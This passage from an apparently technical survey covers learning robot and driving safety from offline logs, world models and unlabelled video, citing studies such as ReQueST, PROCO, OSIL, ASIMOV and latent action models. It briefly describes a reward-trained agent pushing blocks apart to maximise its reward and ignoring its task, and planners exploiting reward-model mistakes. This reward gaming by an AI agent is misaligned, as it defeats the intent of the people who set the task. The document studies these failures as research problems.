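The driving study used near misses more simply. Its formula lowered the safety score when another road user came within a metre of the car in a generated video, even without a collision. This penalty discourages close passes but does not estimate how often they would lead to crashes.

In traffic, it is harder to work out what would have happened if someone had reacted later, and a world model seems a natural tool for this. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with the usual method, which gives the model the video up to the moment of decision and a different path for the car, but not the rest of the recording. Suppose the rest of the recording shows a red car coming out of a side street. If nothing in the earlier video showed that it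 would, the model may generate a plausible future without the red car, leaving out the event that made the situation dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues checked this in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun a scene with a different path and see what followed. Predictions from two driving world models did not match the results. The researchers then used the rest of the recording to reconstruct the visible parts of the scene, shifted them to the camera's new position and used the model to fill in only what was missing. This recovered much of what the ordinary predictions had lost. The method assumes that other road users behave as they did in the recording, which is reasonable for only about a second, before they have time to react. That may be long enough to study a late braking decision, but not a chain of evasive manoeuvres.

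### Synthetic rare events

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, can generate scenes that the company's cars have never encountered. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. After further training, it can produce the output of Waymo's cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can describe a scene in words or change the road layout, the traffic or the car's path. The examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a car ahead driving into tree branches.

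The knowledge behind these scenes comes mostly from other people's cameras, so it can fill gaps in the fleet's own record. But general video also has survivorship bias. Someone who films a tornado from a safe distance records how it looks, not what it does to a car's steering. What a simulation has to get right therefore depends on its purpose. A simulated elephant mainly has to look and move like a real one if the test is whether the driving software notices it and slows down. Finding the speed at which a car loses its grip on a flooded road requires simulated water that acts on the tyres as real water would, and a realistic picture does not guarantee that.

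Waymo also proposes using the model to test whether a car that gave way could safely have driven on. The answer depends on how accurately the model simulates physics and preserves what happened in the recorded drive. The company's announcement shows many simulated scenes but reports no comparison between simulated and real crashes. The scenes also don't show how often such events occur, because the engineers decide how many tornadoes to generate. A policy trained on them could learn how to respond to a tornado, but deciding whether it should slow down for every dark cloud requires knowing how often tornadoes occur, which has to come from real records.

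## Where the judgement of harm comes from

Real records of states and actions can show how often an event happens, but not whether it is bad. Suppose two companies have identical docks and identical logs, in which one crate a day goes over the edge. The first ships glassware and loses the crate by accident. The second collects scrap metal, and its driver tips the crate into a container below. A learning method that uses only these logs must treat the fall the same way in both places, so it will be wrong in one of them. A longer log or a larger network would not help, because the two logs would still match.

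In practice, a driver carrying glass would probably brake near the edge, while one dumping scrap might not. But a learner can use that difference only if it assumes that people avoid harm, and that assumption is not in the log either.

Li and colleagues' learner avoided lava even with false rewards. Its judgement of harm came from a rule that ended a run when the agent touched lava, combined with a preference for longer runs. If runs had ended at the goal instead, the same preference could have kept the agent away from the goal.

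In DSRL, the simulators' programmers decided what counts as a cost. For the bag of Skittles, the researchers labelled each spill by hand. Both approaches need a record that contains the harm. If the record contains no harm, designers can use people's opinions of imagined behaviour, written rules, the conduct of careful people, or reports of accidents elsewhere.

### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can condemn a fall that never happened if a world model can generate a video of it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method on this idea called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It combines a world model with a group of networks that predict whether a user would rate each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A program then searches for imagined sequences that maximize

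J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where τ is the sequence, J measures how useful the user's rating would be, and p is the sequence's probability according to the world model. If λ is zero, the sequences may be too strange for a person to judge. If it is very large, they are too ordinary to be informative.

The researchers used four versions of J. The first favours sequences on which the networks' predictions differ, and the second favours sequences unlike any the user has rated. The third favours sequences with the highest predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit. The fourth favours sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to add examples of danger that cautious behaviour would never produce. The user rates the sequences, the networks train on the ratings, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions.

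In a simple navigation task, the networks learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. However, computer programs with access to the right answers stood in for users in these tests, and the world model learned from random movement, which on a real dock would include falls.

Rahtz and colleagues replaced both with people in their 2022 study. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring a simulated 3D arena, which they were told to cover thoroughly while avoiding the unsafe parts. A network learned from about 10 million frames to predict what the agent would see after each movement. In another 10 person-hours, contractors watched short clips generated by this network and rated how well the agent was doing by drawing a curve between −1 and 1 for each clip. The curve was supposed to rise as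 the agent neared an apple it had to collect and drop below zero when it came close to the edge. The finished agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 steps and planned again.

The conventional agent that fell more than 900 times came from the same study. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the conventional agent collected all three. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half of its attempts.

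The researchers then removed every unsafe run from the contractors' recordings, trained a new world model, and collected new curves for its clips. This made no significant difference to how often the finished agent fell, probably because the agent didn't need recorded falls to learn to avoid the edge. The contractors could see the edge in the clips, knew the agent could fall from it, and gave low scores to any position near it. The agent therefore turned back before it reached the part of the arena missing from its world model's training data. The latent safety filter for the Skittles had no such scores to learn from, so it needed recorded spills.

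The test compared only 15 runs per condition, from three reward models trained on the same curves, so it could have missed a small effect. The reward model also scored single frames, which don't show speed. On the wet dock, a fast robot would get a low score for being close to the edge when it was already too late to stop. Planning 100 steps ahead can make up for this if the world model predicts momentum correctly.

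A second arena tested a subtler hazard. The conventional agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The agent pushed them apart to get the maximum reward and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its rewards came from people's opinions of the clips instead of from the blocks.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that their method relies to some extent on nearly unsafe states, and their example of the porcelain cup has none. A world model might learn about drops from plastic cups, or the robot might stay safe by keeping close to behaviour that people rated highly, though this was not enough when blocks stood on the way to the apples. The method also needs people who can explore safely, and far fewer people can fly a helicopter through aerobatics than can walk around an arena. Even on the dock, ordinary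 drivers would not spend 160 hours exploring every metre of the edge.

People must also recognise the danger, and they can judge only what the world model generates. World models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the driving models in the previous section often removed the pedestrian just before the impact, so a person who watched such a clip would approve of the drive.

### Turning a written rule into a cost

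A single safety rule, such as "stay half a metre from the edge", applies to every clip. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses rules like this when a log contains few or no violations. Its method, PROCO, gives a language model an explanation of the robot's sensor readings, the safety rule in plain English, and a request to be a little more cautious than the rule. The language model writes a short program that takes the readings and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.

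PROCO checks that the program flags every one of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the steps in the safe log. If the program fails this check, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot pushes a box among hazards, and the rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of one. The first program used exactly that distance and flagged 2% of the safe steps. The second used 0.6 metres, along with a wider margin around pillars, and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres for hazards, and PROCO accepted it.

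PROCO next generates the violations missing from the log. It trains five networks on the log to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, it applies the current policy's actions with some random variation and keeps the predicted sequences that the program flags. It then trains a hazard critic like FISOR's on these sequences and on the log, which it has relabelled with the same program. For the predicted steps, the critic uses the worst of the five predictions. The policy still learns only from the log.

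The extra caution keeps the predictions short. The robot that slides towards the edge from 1 metre away enters a half-metre margin in less than half the time it takes to fall, so prediction errors have less time to accumulate. PROCO normally predicts only one step ahead. When the researchers had it predict five steps ahead, its average cost rose from 0.6 to 4.4 times the limit, with most of the increase in navigation tasks, where the predictions were least accurate.

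Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 DSRL tasks after removing all violations from the data but keeping infeasible states. The remaining data resemble a log from a dock where a supervisor presses an emergency stop just before each accident. They added PROCO to three existing methods, including CAPS, which chooses among several proposed actions according to the cost limit. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks, with cost as a multiple of the limit.

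| Method | Tasks within the limit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

FISOR did badly alone because its critic had no violations to learn from. Returning a tenth of the violations to the data still left it at about seven times the limit, compared with about 0.75 times the limit when combined with PROCO. But PROCO cut rewards by half or more. On the four tasks where a robot must press buttons, FISOR with PROCO earned rewards between −0.03 and 0.08, about as little as the least successful run in the original data. It also still averaged about six violating steps per run, or 0.6 of the limit of 10.

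The program's quality made a large difference. Without the request for extra caution, the average cost was 1.51 times the limit, and without the checks it was 1.45. The checks need the 100 unsafe samples, so the tests do not show what PROCO can do without any accidents. In one task, real violations were useful even though the rule was correct. The rule set a speed limit for a walking robot, but the robot's readings gave only its speed at the end of each step. A program with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 violations because the robot had been faster in the middle of the step. The final version used a 15% margin.

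A mistake in the rule is harder to catch. If the dock's owner writes a rule about the edge but omits people walking behind the robot, the program can flag all 100 recorded falls and still pass. The quota for safe steps can also make the program too cautious. Suppose the drivers spent only 1% of their time within half a metre of the edge and 10% within 3 metres. To meet the quota, the program would have to treat everything within 3 metres as unsafe, and the robot could no longer load the trucks.

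Xue and colleagues prove that any recorded state the critic rates unsafe without PROCO is still rated unsafe with it, however inaccurate the predictions are. This guarantee means little in the setting PROCO was designed for, because there the original critic rates no recorded state unsafe.

The method also needs the robot's readings to contain everything the rule mentions, directly or indirectly. It does not work with camera images, because current models cannot write an accurate program for judging them, and asking a model about every image would cost too much. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead. In either case, the judgement of harm comes from whoever wrote the rule, and the language model mainly turns that rule into numbers.

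### What careful people avoid

People also follow rules that nobody has written down. Constraint inference is a method for trying to recover such rules from behaviour. It assumes that the learner knows what people want and that people usually take the more rewarding option unless something rules it out. The learner then looks for signs of a rule in the rewarding options that people passed up.

Suppose a shortcut along the edge of the dock would save 20 seconds, and drivers would use it on a share q of their trips if it were acceptable. If nobody uses it in n trips, this record is

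1/(1 − q)ⁿ

times as likely if the shortcut is off limits as if it is acceptable. With q = 0.5, ten trips are enough for a ratio of about 1,000.

Drivers have no reason to go to a corner behind some pallets where there is nothing to collect, so q is practically zero and the ratio stays at 1 however long the log is. They may avoid the corner because the floor is rotten or because going there is pointless, and the log doesn't show which. If they would have gone there on 1% of trips, reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 trips.

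The ambiguity matters when the robot's task changes. If the owner starts storing crates in that corner, the robot has a reason to go there but no evidence about whether the floor will hold. A pessimistic learner would refuse, which is right if the floor is rotten but needlessly keeps the robot from doing its job if the floor is sound.

Even the ratio of 1,000 does not prove that the shortcut is dangerous. Drivers may avoid it because it shakes the crates, or because the manager wants it clear for the fire brigade. The record shows that they repeatedly gave up 20 seconds to avoid it, but not whether they would otherwise have risked a scolding or a broken leg. A learner therefore cannot use the record to decide how much risk is acceptable in an emergency.

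Examples of bad conduct can remove some of the ambiguity. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses two sets of recorded runs, neither labelled with reward or cost at individual steps. The smaller set contains "non-preferred" runs that achieved their goal in an unacceptable way, such as car journeys in which the driver ran red lights. The larger set contains successful runs that range from careful to reckless. Because the runs in both sets succeed at the task, differences between the sets are unlikely to reflect pointless behaviour.

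OSIL trains a network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1. It adds these up over a run, with later steps counting slightly less, to get a total C. For a run N from the non-preferred set and a run U from the larger set, the predicted probability that N is worse is

P = exp(C(N)) / (exp(C(N)) + exp(C(U))).

If the totals are 3 and 1, for example, P is 0.88. Training adjusts the network to raise P over many pairs. Raising the cost of a step that is equally common in both sets would not raise P, so the network assigns high costs to steps that are typical of the non-preferred runs. Training therefore turns judgements about whole runs into an estimate for each step. These estimates can still be wrong. If all the rejected runs on the dock happened to involve red crates, the network might assign high costs to red crates, even if something else made those runs harmful.

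The policy then learns to imitate the larger set while keeping the estimated long-term cost low. The weight on cost goes up when the policy's actions look worse than the recorded ones.

Earlier methods made stronger assumptions about the larger set. SafeDICE assumes that each run in it is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Preference-based methods learn to favour the larger set over the non-preferred one, which works well only if most of the larger set is safe. On six DSRL tasks, SafeDICE was usually about as unsafe as plain imitation, and preference learning was somewhat safer. OSIL outperformed the best of these alternatives by a factor of nearly 2.8 and kept its rewards high.

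Burnwal and colleagues also found that OSIL was about as safe as CDT, a method they trained with the true rewards and costs. CDT is a modest standard, because it exceeded the cost limit on most tasks in the FOCAL study.

OSIL performed worse on one navigation task as the researchers reduced the number of non-preferred runs from 50 to 5, because fewer runs cover fewer kinds of bad behaviour. These runs need not contain accidents. A fleet that has never crashed may still have recorded many red-light violations, but somebody has to find them and mark them as non-preferred.

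### Reports of other people's accidents

A hospital injury record already contains a judgement that someone was harmed, because it exists only when a person seeks treatment for an injury. The US system described earlier collects about 500,000 such cases a year, each with a short narrative and a diagnosis. Google DeepMind uses these records in its ASIMOV benchmarks, which test whether AI models understand physical danger.

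For the second version, Jindal and colleagues had an AI model turn each report into a short scenario and propose an action, while another checked the quality. Five people then answered questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much. The type of injury comes from the hospital's diagnosis, but the raters decide how severe it would be and whether the action would help. Of the 287 videos in the benchmark, 193 show no realistic risk of injury, so researchers can detect models that see danger everywhere.

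The researchers also tested whether the leading models of September 2025 could apply a stated limit to a picture. For example, a model might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms and then asked to point to objects the robot can safely pick up. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many of the errors concerned the shape and type of the robot's gripper, which hospital reports don't cover. Training a robotics model on only 200 examples with worked reasoning made it break the limits less often than every major model tested.

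More recently, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a different benchmark, with 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences. Of the reference models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with fully correct decisions on 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. These figures are not comparable with the ASIMOV scores, but they suggest that even strong models of late 2026 often misjudge some part of a dangerous situation.

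Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that plans a robot's tasks while another model controls its movements. They report that it did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work only when the area was clear. In a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds, long enough for the dock robot to travel almost 2 metres at full speed.

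A robot must do more than name an injury. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to the problem that Chen and colleagues found with HazardArena, because it concerns a model's actions as well as its knowledge.

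Developers use injury reports for training as well as testing. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google trained an earlier planning model on ASIMOV questions, some of which came from hospital cases. Training on similar questions can raise a model's score without making its robot safer, so developers still need to test how the robot behaves. The reports can also help improve written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes "robot constitutions", which are lists of rules written in ordinary language by people or AI models. Automatic amendments improved the rules' results on the first ASIMOV benchmark.

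Hospital records omit ruined goods and most damage that builds up slowly, such as a back worn out by years of lifting. A robot that learned about harm only from these records would have no reason to protect a porcelain cup unless the broken pieces might cut someone.

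## Video that does not show which action was taken

A robot may know from a rule or an injury report that a fall is harmful, but it still needs to know which of its actions would cause or prevent one. Ordinary video does not record which action was taken. For example, a video may show a car slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour without showing whether the driver braked, the road started to climb, or something struck the car.

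A model can learn to predict danger from such video without learning how to prevent it. Suppose a camera above the loading dock records 1,000 vehicles heading for the edge, and 990 stop and ten fall. The model could learn which approaches tend to end in a fall, which is enough to switch on a warning light. But the robot has to choose between braking, steering and driving on. The hazard critic described earlier has to give each action a score, Q(s, a), and the video shows only how dangerous each state was with the recorded drivers in control.

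Other sensors can supply some of the missing information. *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (2026) describes a way to label the filming car's manoeuvres ten times a second, using its recorded position, speed and turning rate. The method also needs a detailed map to identify lane changes, because even an exact record of the car's path would not show them. Most video on the web comes with neither sensor records nor a map.

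### Working out the action from its result

An inverse dynamics model is a network that compares frames from before and after an action and predicts what the action was. Researchers train it on a small amount of video with recorded actions, then use it to label a much larger collection. A policy or world model can then learn from that collection as if the actions had been recorded. Labelling an action is easier than predicting what someone will do, because the later frames show the result. For example, the model can label a left turn without inferring the driver's intentions.

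OpenAI's VPT used this method in 2022 to learn Minecraft. Its labeller learned from contractors' recorded mouse and keyboard actions, then labelled 270,000 hours of YouTube video for a policy to imitate. In the tests by Hafner and colleagues described earlier, this policy obtained sticks in 53% of games but never made a stone pickaxe. Their own imitation agent, which learned directly from the contractors' recorded actions in task-relevant parts of the data, did much better. The newer agent also had a different design and received the current task as an input, so labelling errors may not explain the difference.

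Labels are least reliable when an action has little visible effect, which is often the case in an emergency. Braking on the wet dock slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second, so over a tenth of a second it shortens the distance travelled by only 5 millimetres. On a dry floor with four times the grip, braking shortens it by 2 centimetres. If each pixel covers 1 centimetre, a labeller that compares frames a tenth of a second apart could easily miss the braking on the wet dock. Over half a second, braking there shortens the distance by 12.5 centimetres, but by then the sliding robot from the earlier example has almost reached the edge.

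### Compressing the change into a code

A latent action model starts without any action labels. It consists of two networks that train together:

z = g(o, o′) and ô′ = f(o, z).

Here o is the current frame and o′ is the next one. The inverse network g compares them and produces a code z, called the latent action. The forward network f predicts the next frame, ô′, from o and z. Training reduces the squared difference between o′ and ô′. The designer limits how much information z can hold, so z can only summarise what changed instead of encoding the whole next frame. If the robot is the only thing moving, the best short summary is roughly what the robot did.

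To get a policy, a program assigns a code to each recorded step, and a network learns to predict that code from the current frame. A small decoder, trained on a few runs with recorded actions, then translates the codes into motor commands. Alternatively, the forward network can serve as a world model, with another small network translating commands into codes.

Actions are hard to infer from video because other things move too. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) examines a simplified model whose networks are linear, meaning they only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results. It splits each change between frames into q, the part the agent caused, and ε, everything else. If neither part is correlated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

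Suppose a robot and a passing truck appear in different parts of the picture. One number describes the robot's movement and has a variance of 1, and another describes the truck's and has a variance of 4. If the code can hold only one number, describing the robot leaves an error of 4 and describing the truck leaves an error of 1. Training minimizes the error, so the code describes the truck. A code with two numbers could describe both movements, but nothing would indicate which one the robot can control.

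In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove that in a linear model with sufficiently varied outside changes, the best solution always puts information about those changes into the code. The forward network never sees the next frame, so it can learn about an unexpected change only through the code. They tested this on LAPA, an existing latent action model, with pairs of recordings in which different robots made the same movement. They gave the inverse network the current frame from one recording and the next frame from the other. The forward network's prediction looked more like the second robot, although its input frame showed the first.

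A latent action code can capture part of what happens in the next frame without containing the whole picture. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained latent action models on a large collection of YouTube videos. When they spliced unrelated clips together, the prediction error at the cut was at least double the usual error, so the codes could not simply copy the next frame. Some of the codes still captured a man walking into a room, but not the exact colour of his shirt.

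### Tests with moving backgrounds

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much distracting movement matters. They recorded 5,000 expert runs for each of four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Videos played in the background, the camera shook and the bodies changed colour. The researchers left the actions visible in at most 128 of each body's 5,000 runs, or about 2.5%, and hid them in the rest. They compared each policy with one that imitated the experts with every action visible, and a score of 1 means that the two did equally well.

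LAPO, the latent action method that many others build on, did worse than simply imitating the few labelled runs. An improved version, LAOM, roughly doubled LAPO's performance but did only slightly better than imitation. Both methods used the labels only at the end, to train the decoder. Also using these labels while LAOM was learning its codes raised its score to 0.44 with 128 labelled runs.

The early labels help the model find the part of the change that the agent controls. Without them, LAOM needed codes of 8,192 numbers to capture the actions along with everything else, and its policy had to predict all those numbers. Reducing the codes to 64 numbers lowered LAOM's performance by 63%, but by only 16% if it had labels from the start. The version with early labels also identified actions against new backgrounds better than an inverse dynamics model with the same labels, probably because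 it had also learned from all the unlabelled video.

In this experiment, the labelled and unlabelled runs came from the same bodies and the same simulator. For most web video, nobody can go back and record the actions, such as which pedals a driver pressed. Nikulin and colleagues suggest tracking people's hands as a substitute for recorded actions, but acknowledge that real video may need more or fewer labels than their simulations did.

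In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the early labels with an outline of the agent. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general-purpose model for separating objects in images, tracks the agent through the video. Their method, MaskLAM, counts prediction errors only inside the outline, so describing a passing truck no longer improves the result. The networks still receive the full frame, because the agent's movement may depend on something it touches.

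The table shows how well the resulting policies performed, where 1 is the expert's level. LAPO-Slots divides the scene into objects before learning the codes.

| Method | Help while learning the codes | Four bodies, still background | Four bodies, moving background | Robot arm, still background | Robot arm, moving background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| LAPO-Slots | Division into objects | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
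| MaskLAM | Outline from SAM 2.1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 labelled steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Outlines helped a great deal, but labels still gave much better results for the four bodies when the background moved. MaskLAM's codes contained about as much information about the actions as the codes learned with labels. Fechner and colleagues suspect that labels produce codes that hold up better when the policy drifts into unfamiliar situations. On the arm tasks, MaskLAM did no better than LAPO-Slots. It also needs some labels for its decoder, although about 2,000 labelled steps were nearly enough for the arm. The four-body scores are not comparable with the 0.44 above, because those tests used four background videos instead of 60.

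An outline of the robot or vehicle has two drawbacks for learning about hazards. A forward network trained only on the robot's own pixels does not learn to predict what a pedestrian will do, so another model has to predict that. Also, a dashcam usually shows little or nothing of the car carrying it. The car's motion appears as movement in the rest of the picture, which an outline of the car would exclude.

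### Planning with someone else's movements

Suppose a person stands beside the robot's route and steps into its path on one approach in ten. A latent action model could learn one code for "the robot goes forward and the person waits" and another for "the robot goes forward and the person steps out". A planner that searches the codes for the best outcome will choose the first and predict a safe trip. The robot can go forward but cannot make the person wait, so if it keeps going when the person steps out, it will hit them on one approach in ten.

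In Garrido and colleagues' model, codes can control other people in this way. The researchers took the code for a man walking in one clip and applied it to a clip of two people standing. In the predicted video, the person closest to where the man had been in the first clip began to walk. A planner that can choose any code could therefore move people in its predictions as if they were part of the robot.

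This experiment did not measure accidents. Planning methods can make the same mistake even when they have the true actions. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The other earns 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A planner that searches for the best combined sequence of actions and outcomes finds the 10 and takes the risky action, as if it could also choose the outcome.

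One remedy is to learn separate codes for the agent's behaviour and for how the world responds. The planner tries each behaviour against each response and chooses the one whose worst result is best. In the example, it compares worst results of −10 and 4 and takes the safer action. This approach did better than earlier methods on several simulated driving tasks. But it learned from recordings that included actions, which made it possible to separate the two sets of codes.

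Another option is to let the planner choose only real actions and have a translator convert them into codes. This stops the planner from choosing what the person does, but the translation may hide the danger. Garrido and colleagues trained their translator to minimise squared error, which favours the average code for each action. In the dock example, the average code for going forward would be nine parts waiting to one part stepping out, so the predicted video might show the person hardly moving. Their translator had a related problem when it received the actions without the preceding images. The right code depends on the camera's position, and the translator learned one that produced no movement at all.

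In driving, a single code can also conflate the car's own motion with another vehicle's. *DynVLA* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car moving forward and the car ahead moving backward. Either could close the gap between them at 2 metres per second. If the robot's car is moving towards a parked one, stopping removes the danger, but if the other car is reversing, stopping alone does not. The roadside in the image can show which car is moving, but a model trained only to predict images need not give the two cases different codes.

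DynVLA has separate codes for the car and its surroundings. During training, a small network tries to recover the car's recorded motion from the car's codes, with a penalty for errors. The codes must also predict the next image and the next overhead map of the scene. DynVLA scored higher on the NAVSIM driving benchmark than the other methods the study compared. Its training depends on a record of the car's true motion, so this remedy also needs labels.

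### How few labelled hours are enough

Dreamer 4, the agent that found diamonds after training on recorded play, can learn from unlabelled video without inferring any codes. When the actions are missing, its world model receives a fixed placeholder and learns the range of things that might happen next. It then learns how actions narrow that range from video that includes them. Because the model uses no codes inferred from the next frame, it has to predict another character's step instead of treating it as an action the agent can choose.

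Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them actions for only some of it. They compared 16 predicted frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, with what had happened. The table places each result on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without actions, to 100%, for one trained with all the actions. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy, and SSIM measures how well the structure of the image matches.

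| Actions available in training | Test setting | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Same kinds of places | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | Same kinds of places | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from the Overworld | Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

So labels for about 4% of the video gave most of the benefit. The last row tests whether the effects of actions transfer to the Nether, a red underworld full of lava, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. The model had seen video of both places, but no actions from either. That video was important, because a model trained only on the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, made poor predictions when started from a Nether scene.

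The transfer was easier than it would be for most robots, because the player's body and controls are the same in all three places. The scores also average over ordinary play, so they don't show whether the model correctly predicts the step that takes a player into lava. For the dock, the content of the labelled hours may matter more than their number. A hundred hours of gentle driving on a dry floor would teach a model what the steering and brakes normally do, but not what hard braking does on a wet floor.

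### A body unlike the one in the film

Robot developers now rely heavily on video because recordings that include the robot's actions are scarce. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation*, the company's Cosmos 3 model learned from 348 million videos but only 8 million action samples. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* describes a model that learns how objects behave from large-scale video and then needs fine-tuning for each new kind of robot.

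*Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the company's results for Praxis-1, which succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on a robotics benchmark. After half an hour of examples, it also enabled a legged humanoid to clear a pile of planks in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and a success rate does not show how much damage the failures would do.

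Most people in web videos have two hands and two legs, while the dock robot has wheels. 1X reduces this mismatch by designing its NEO robot to move much like a human. The company's model generates a video of the task from a written instruction, then works out the robot's movements from that video. Other researchers describe actions in terms that apply to many bodies. *CLAP* (Shorinwa, 2026) first trains a world model on unlabelled video of people and robots using latent actions, then links the model to the position and orientation of the robot's hand or gripper. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the wrist and how far the hand has closed. Its models helped two kinds of robot raise their success rate on seven real tasks from 40% to 81%, but this also required learning from the robots' own failures.

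Other evidence for transfer between bodies is mixed. Garrido and colleagues trained a model only on ordinary video, then used robot recordings to train a small translator that connected it to an arm's commands. The model planned simple arm movements about as well as a comparable model trained with robot actions from the start, though less well than the best specialised model. In simulations with moving backgrounds, Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three bodies and used labelled runs from a fourth. This worked no better than imitating the labelled runs alone.

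A shared description of movement also leaves out what each body can survive and how quickly it can stop. Video of the loading dock might show workers hopping down from the edge unhurt, but the same drop could wreck a robot. A person walking at 2 metres per second can usually stop within a step or two on a floor where the wheeled robot would need 2 metres. If a model trained on video of the workers predicts that the robot will stop just as quickly, it can forecast a safe stop when the robot would actually go over the edge.

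## Hidden causes behind the behaviour observed

A log that records every action correctly can still mislead a learner if it leaves out why people acted as they did. Drivers usually slow down because they have seen something. If the camera misses it, the log may show slow vehicles crashing more often than fast ones, with nothing to explain the difference.

A confounder is a cause of both the observed action and its outcome that is missing from the record. Ice, for example, makes drivers slow down and also makes vehicles crash. Statisticians therefore distinguish between seeing an action and setting it, which is called an intervention. P(crash | slow) is the crash rate on trips where drivers happened to slow down. P(crash | do(slow)) is the rate that would result if someone made every vehicle slow down, whatever the road was like. A robot that chooses its own speed needs to know the result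 of setting it, but an ordinary log records only what happened when other people chose their speeds.

### Ice that the camera misses

Suppose a fleet of delivery vans makes 100,000 trips, 20% of them on icy roads. The drivers can see the ice, and they slow down on 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones.

| Road | Speed | Trips | Crash rate | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | Slow | 18,000 | 4% | 720 |
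| Icy | Fast | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Dry | Slow | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| Dry | Fast | 72,000 | 0.5% | 360 |

The camera can't distinguish icy roads from dry ones, so the learner's record doesn't include road conditions. Slowing down cuts the crash rate to a fifth on either kind of road. But the record contains 26,000 slow trips with 728 crashes, a rate of 2.8%, and 74,000 fast trips with 760 crashes, a rate of 1.0%. Slowing down looks nearly three times as dangerous as driving fast because 69% of the slow trips were on ice, compared with 3% of the fast ones.

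To find the effect of setting the speed, we keep the four crash rates but give both speeds the same mixture of roads:

P(crash | do(slow)) = 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.88%

P(crash | do(fast)) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 4.4%

Slowing down is therefore five times safer. A learner that relied on the record would always drive fast, expecting to crash on 1.0% of trips. It would actually crash on 4.4%, about three times the drivers' rate of 1.5%. A robot that imitated the drivers but could not see ice would slow down as often as they do, on 26% of trips, but it would choose those trips at random and still crash on 3.5% of all trips.

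More data of the same kind would make the estimates of 2.8% and 1.0% more precise, but would not show whether slowing down is safer. A region that never has ice could have the same two rates because other vehicles run into slow vans from behind. The two regions would then produce identical records of speeds and crashes, even though slowing down would be safer in the icy region and driving fast would be safer in the other. Pessimism does not remove the error, because the record contains tens of thousands of examples of both actions. Inferring the drivers' actions from video would not help either, since the data would still be missing the ice.

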